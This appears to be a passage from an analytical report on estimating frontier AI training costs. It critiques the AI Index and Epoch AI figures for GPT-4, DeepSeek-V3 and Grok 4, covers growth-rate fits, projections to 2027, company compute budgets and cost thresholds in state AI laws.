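The 2024 edition's figure of $78,352,034 for GPT-4 implies a precision that the method lacks. Cottier and colleagues treat chip-hours as accurate only to within a factor of three, so the cost could be anywhere from $26 million to $235 million, even before any error in the price. The extra digits help others reproduce the calculation in a spreadsheet, but "about $80 million" would be better in a published chart. The 2025 edition rounds to $79 million, which is still more precise than the evidence supports.

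A simple formula shows how far the AI Index's close relationship between cost and compute is built into the method. When Epoch estimates compute from hardware, the chip-hours cancel out of the ratio:

cost ÷ compute = price per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate)

The price of a unit of compute has varied much less than the amount of compute used in training. The 2025 Stanford AI Index reports that Nvidia's H100 delivers 17 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price as the P100 from 2016. Training compute grew almost seven-million-fold from the original Transformer to Gemini Ultra. A chart of estimated cost against compute over that range will show a strong relationship almost regardless of what companies actually paid.

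Some estimates are less circular. For Llama 3.1-405B, the compute estimate comes from the parameter and token counts, while Meta reported the chip-hours separately. But a larger calculation needs more chip time, so readers learn little from even a sound correlation here.

### DeepSeek-V3's $6 million

DeepSeek defines this number clearly in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant. It then assumed a rental price of $2 per hour for the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market:

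2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's cost figure, like the AI Index's, estimates the final training run at cloud prices. DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the factor-of-six rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations during the main training, which implies a utilization rate of 35%, within the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so it used a smaller share of the chips' capacity than that.

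The price per chip-hour makes more difference. The AI Index's figure for Llama 3.1-405B implies about $5.51 per H100-hour, and at that price DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $15.4 million. Llama's published cost is 30 times DeepSeek-V3's, although it used only 11 times as many chip-hours. Part of the price difference may be justified, because DeepSeek's H800s have the same peak speed as H100s but move data more slowly.

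The 2025 edition notes that the $6 million figure is disputed, and much of that dispute goes back to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. According to TechSpot, the firm put DeepSeek's total investment in servers at around $1.6 billion and its operating costs at $944 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the firm put the number of chips at about 60,000, including 30,000 H20s, a model Nvidia made to comply with later US export rules.

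These figures cover the cost of buying and running a fleet that DeepSeek shares with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also uses the chips for trading, so they don't contradict DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 chips, about 3% of the fleet. Even at the illustrative $30,000 per chip, which is probably low for H800s with their servers and network, buying that cluster would have cost $61 million.

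DeepSeek-V3's development cost lies between $6 million and the billions that SemiAnalysis describes, but there isn't enough public information to say where. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of compute spending as final runs did at MiniMax or Z.ai, the compute bill would be about $25–45 million before salaries. The $6 million leaves out salaries and research, as critics point out, but so do the AI Index's estimates for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, so it would be unfair to add those costs to DeepSeek's figure alone.

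*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the work that final-run figures omit. Its developers tried four settings for a single stage of post-training, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, using about 37,000 chip-hours in total. That is seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training. The Olmo 3 developers chose to report elapsed training time instead of a headline dollar cost, but note that this time would cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour.

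## Forecasting from the estimates and checking the forecasts

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They extrapolated from GPT-4's amortized cost, using the rate at which costs had grown since 2016. As of December 2026, the highest public estimate for a named model appears to be about $500 million, but developers disclose so little about their latest models that a billion-dollar run may already have taken place.

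### How to fit a growth rate

Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of each model's cost by publication date, because a cost that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Their slope of 0.38 means that costs grow by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4, each year and double roughly every nine months.

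The line covers only models that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Without this filter, a year with many small models would pull the line down even if the largest runs kept getting more expensive. The team started with 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and based its main result on 41 of them.

A growth rate can be accurate even when the individual cost estimates are not, because an error that changes every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. For example, the study's cloud-price estimates are about twice its amortized costs on average, but the cloud-price estimates grow 2.5× a year and the amortized costs grow 2.4×, a difference that is not statistically significant.

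Random errors in individual estimates also partly cancel out across 41 models. Errors that change over time are more of a problem. Suppose the estimates were accurate in 2016 but had drifted to twice the true cost by 2024. The drift would raise the annual growth factor by about 9%, so a true rate of 2.2× would look like 2.4×. Secrecy could cause an error in the other direction, because the fitted line is too flat if the most expensive recent models lack cost estimates.

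The line is also a poor guide to any particular model's cost. Publication date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of amortized cost, so frontier models from the same period can differ widely in cost.

### The published growth rates

The first two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covered 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The study reported rates in orders of magnitude per year (0.49 for all systems and 0.2 for large-scale ones), which the table shows as yearly factors.

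| Source and cost measured | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023), hardware cost, all systems | 124 | 3.1× | 2.3–3.6× |
| Epoch AI (2023), hardware cost, large-scale systems | 25 | 1.6× | 1.3–2.5× |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortized cost | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortized cost without TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud prices | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
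| Epoch AI dashboard (November 2026), training cost | – | 3.5× | – |

The 2023 study estimated cost without using the number of chips each developer had used. It divided a model's training compute by the compute that a dollar of hardware would buy, assuming 35% utilization and a two-year working life for each chip. The estimated growth rate of cost is therefore roughly the growth rate of compute minus the rate of improvement in compute per dollar. When the author repeated the calculation with the prices of the GPUs actually used for 48 systems, the costs about doubled. The growth rate fell slightly, but only because the sample was smaller.

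The low rate for large-scale systems in that study comes mostly from how it selected them. It chose models that used far more compute than the average for their time, and some early ones, such as DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were extremely large. Starting a trend line from such high points makes later growth look slow. The author pointed out that the rate couldn't stay this low for long, because ordinary systems would soon overtake the large-scale ones.

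TPUs also affect the estimated growth rate. Removing the models whose cost depends on an estimated TPU price raises the rate in Cottier and colleagues' study from 2.4× to about 3× a year (3.0× in their table and 2.9× in their text), a statistically significant change. Those models make up 19 of the 41 in the study, so nearly half the data behind the best-known growth rate depends on a rough guess at the price of Google's chips.

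The dashboard's 3.5× is consistent with its other figures. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of 3.4× a year. Much of the gap between 3.5× and 2.4× is probably due to the period covered, since a trend that starts in 2020 leaves out the unusually large game-playing systems of the 2010s.

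Longer training runs account for part of the growth in cost. Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate that training times grew 1.2× a year, which would mean the hardware used at any one time grew 2× a year. Training runs can't keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI models the limit as an opportunity cost. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain run length, starting early is no longer worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, costs would grow about 2× a year instead of 2.4×.

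### The projection to 2027

OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, 3.8 years before the start of 2027. The projection is therefore:

cost at the start of 2027 = starting cost × (yearly growth factor)^3.8

With an amortized cost of $40 million and growth of 2.4× a year, this gives $1.1 billion. The table shows the results for each end of the 90% interval and for the AI Index's cloud-price estimate, which has to be projected at the cloud-price growth rate.

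| Starting cost of GPT-4 | Low growth rate | Central growth rate | High growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million (amortized) | $0.56 billion at 2.0× | $1.1 billion at 2.4× | $2.3 billion at 2.9× |
| $78 million (cloud prices) | $1.3 billion at 2.1× | $2.5 billion at 2.5× | $5.7 billion at 3.1× |

Starting from $78 million brings the first billion-dollar run forward by almost a year, from late 2026 to around the end of 2025. Both dates are valid because the two rows measure different types of cost. A forecast is therefore hard to check unless it specifies which type it uses.

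These ranges are too narrow because they include only the uncertainty in the growth rate. They leave out the error in the starting cost, which carries over in full to the forecast. The error range for GPT-4's amortized cost is $12 million to $160 million. Even if growth of 2.4× a year is right, that error alone produces forecasts from $0.3 billion to $4.5 billion.

The calculation also applies the growth rate of an average top-ten model to the most expensive model of its time. Record costs can jump and then stay flat for a while, even when the average grows steadily.

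### Grok 4 and earlier forecasts

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is the best-documented test so far. Epoch AI estimated its training cost in two ways and got $490 million both times. The first method multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2. The second is an amortized cost, including electricity. Epoch puts the electricity at 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25–62 million at the prices it assumed.

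The agreement between the methods is evidence about the price per chip-hour but not about the number of chip-hours, because both methods use the same number. Epoch derived that number from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how much it had scaled up training.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Performing the listed compute of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would take a utilization rate of 57%, above the usual 30–50%. Some of the arithmetic may have used a faster 8-bit format, or one of the figures may be inaccurate. At 40% utilization, the same compute would have cost about $700 million.

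Growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million gives a projection of about $300 million for July 2025, with an interval of $200 million to $470 million. If the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is right, it cost slightly more than the top of that interval, and the increase from GPT-4 was 2.9× a year. Using the AI Index's $78 million for GPT-4 instead gives an increase of only 2.2× a year. Most of the difference between these rates arises because GPT-4's cost at cloud prices is twice its amortized cost, while the two methods give about the same cost for Grok 4.

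Forecasts from the 2023 study had mixed success. The most expensive system in its data was Minerva, at $3.27 million. Extending that cost for three years at the growth rate for all systems gives about $100 million, a fifth of Grok 4's estimated cost. The growth rate for large-scale systems gives only $13 million. The author expected such problems and made a separate best guess, partly from intuition, of $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost is well within that interval.

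The adjusted guess did much better than the fitted lines, mainly because it started from a more realistic cost. Long-range forecasts in the same study diverge quickly. If costs kept growing at the rate for all systems, the most expensive run would pass $233 billion (about 1% of US GDP in 2021) in 2032. The study's best guess, which assumed slower growth after 2025, was 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062.

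Dario Amodei made a more aggressive forecast in an April 2024 interview that Cottier and colleagues cite. He expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion on one within the following two years. The public evidence doesn't clearly support either figure. Epoch AI reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, cost an estimated $130 million to $1.2 billion, so only the top of that range reaches $1 billion.

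Amodei was talking about the whole industry, though, and may have known about runs that never became public or counted more than the final run. His prediction of a $10 billion run is harder to defend, since no public estimate is close to that figure.

### The models of 2026

Epoch's data shows no clear sign of a new cost record in 2026. In Poleg's chart of that data, which runs to July 2026, the highest amortized cost is roughly ten times GPT-4's, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars. The model with that cost is probably still Grok 4. A tenfold increase over 3.3 years is growth of 2× a year, the bottom of the interval. The central projection for July 2026 was about $720 million, so the record had fallen behind the projection after being ahead of it in mid-2025.

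The data include so few recent models that the lack of a new record is weak evidence that costs stopped rising. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Greenblatt based his guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, not on details of the run.

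At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. A year's improvement in chips would lower that to around $700 million. On H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization, the same compute would cost $1.4 billion. If Greenblatt's guess is roughly right, the billion-dollar projection was about right too. The projection remains unconfirmed until Anthropic publishes the chip-hours or someone finds a better way to estimate them.

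### One training run and a company's compute budget

Company accounts are now much better documented than individual training runs, but they measure something different. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 20 training runs like Grok 4's. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million.

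Most of this compute spending doesn't go to final training runs. It also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, the source of most of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the quarter. Dividing a company's compute spending by the number of models it released would therefore greatly overstate the cost of each final run.

Chip counts support the same conclusion. Epoch AI converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If all those chips worked on one run at full efficiency, they would complete Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in six days.

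Spending on research and on the final run can move in opposite directions, so looking only at final runs can wrongly suggest that a developer is cutting back. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but its research and development compute spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included.

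The accounts do help with one part of the forecast, whether a developer could afford a billion-dollar run. Anthropic spent at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter, so $1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's spending. A lack of money is unlikely to prevent such a run, although the company might prefer to use its chips for something else.

Converting these budgets into chip-hours is difficult because prices depend heavily on the contract. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, blames its operating loss that quarter mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. The AI Index prices every run at a three-year rate, so its method would miss this extra cost. Anthropic has committed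 to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, partly to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

### Dollar thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also used compute costs to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud market prices when training began. New York's RAISE Act had a similar $100 million test when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and later amendments removed the test. The act now relies on the 10^26 threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140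 million, so a model that exceeded SB 1047's compute threshold would usually have exceeded its cost threshold too. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, that much compute would cost less than $100 million within about a year.
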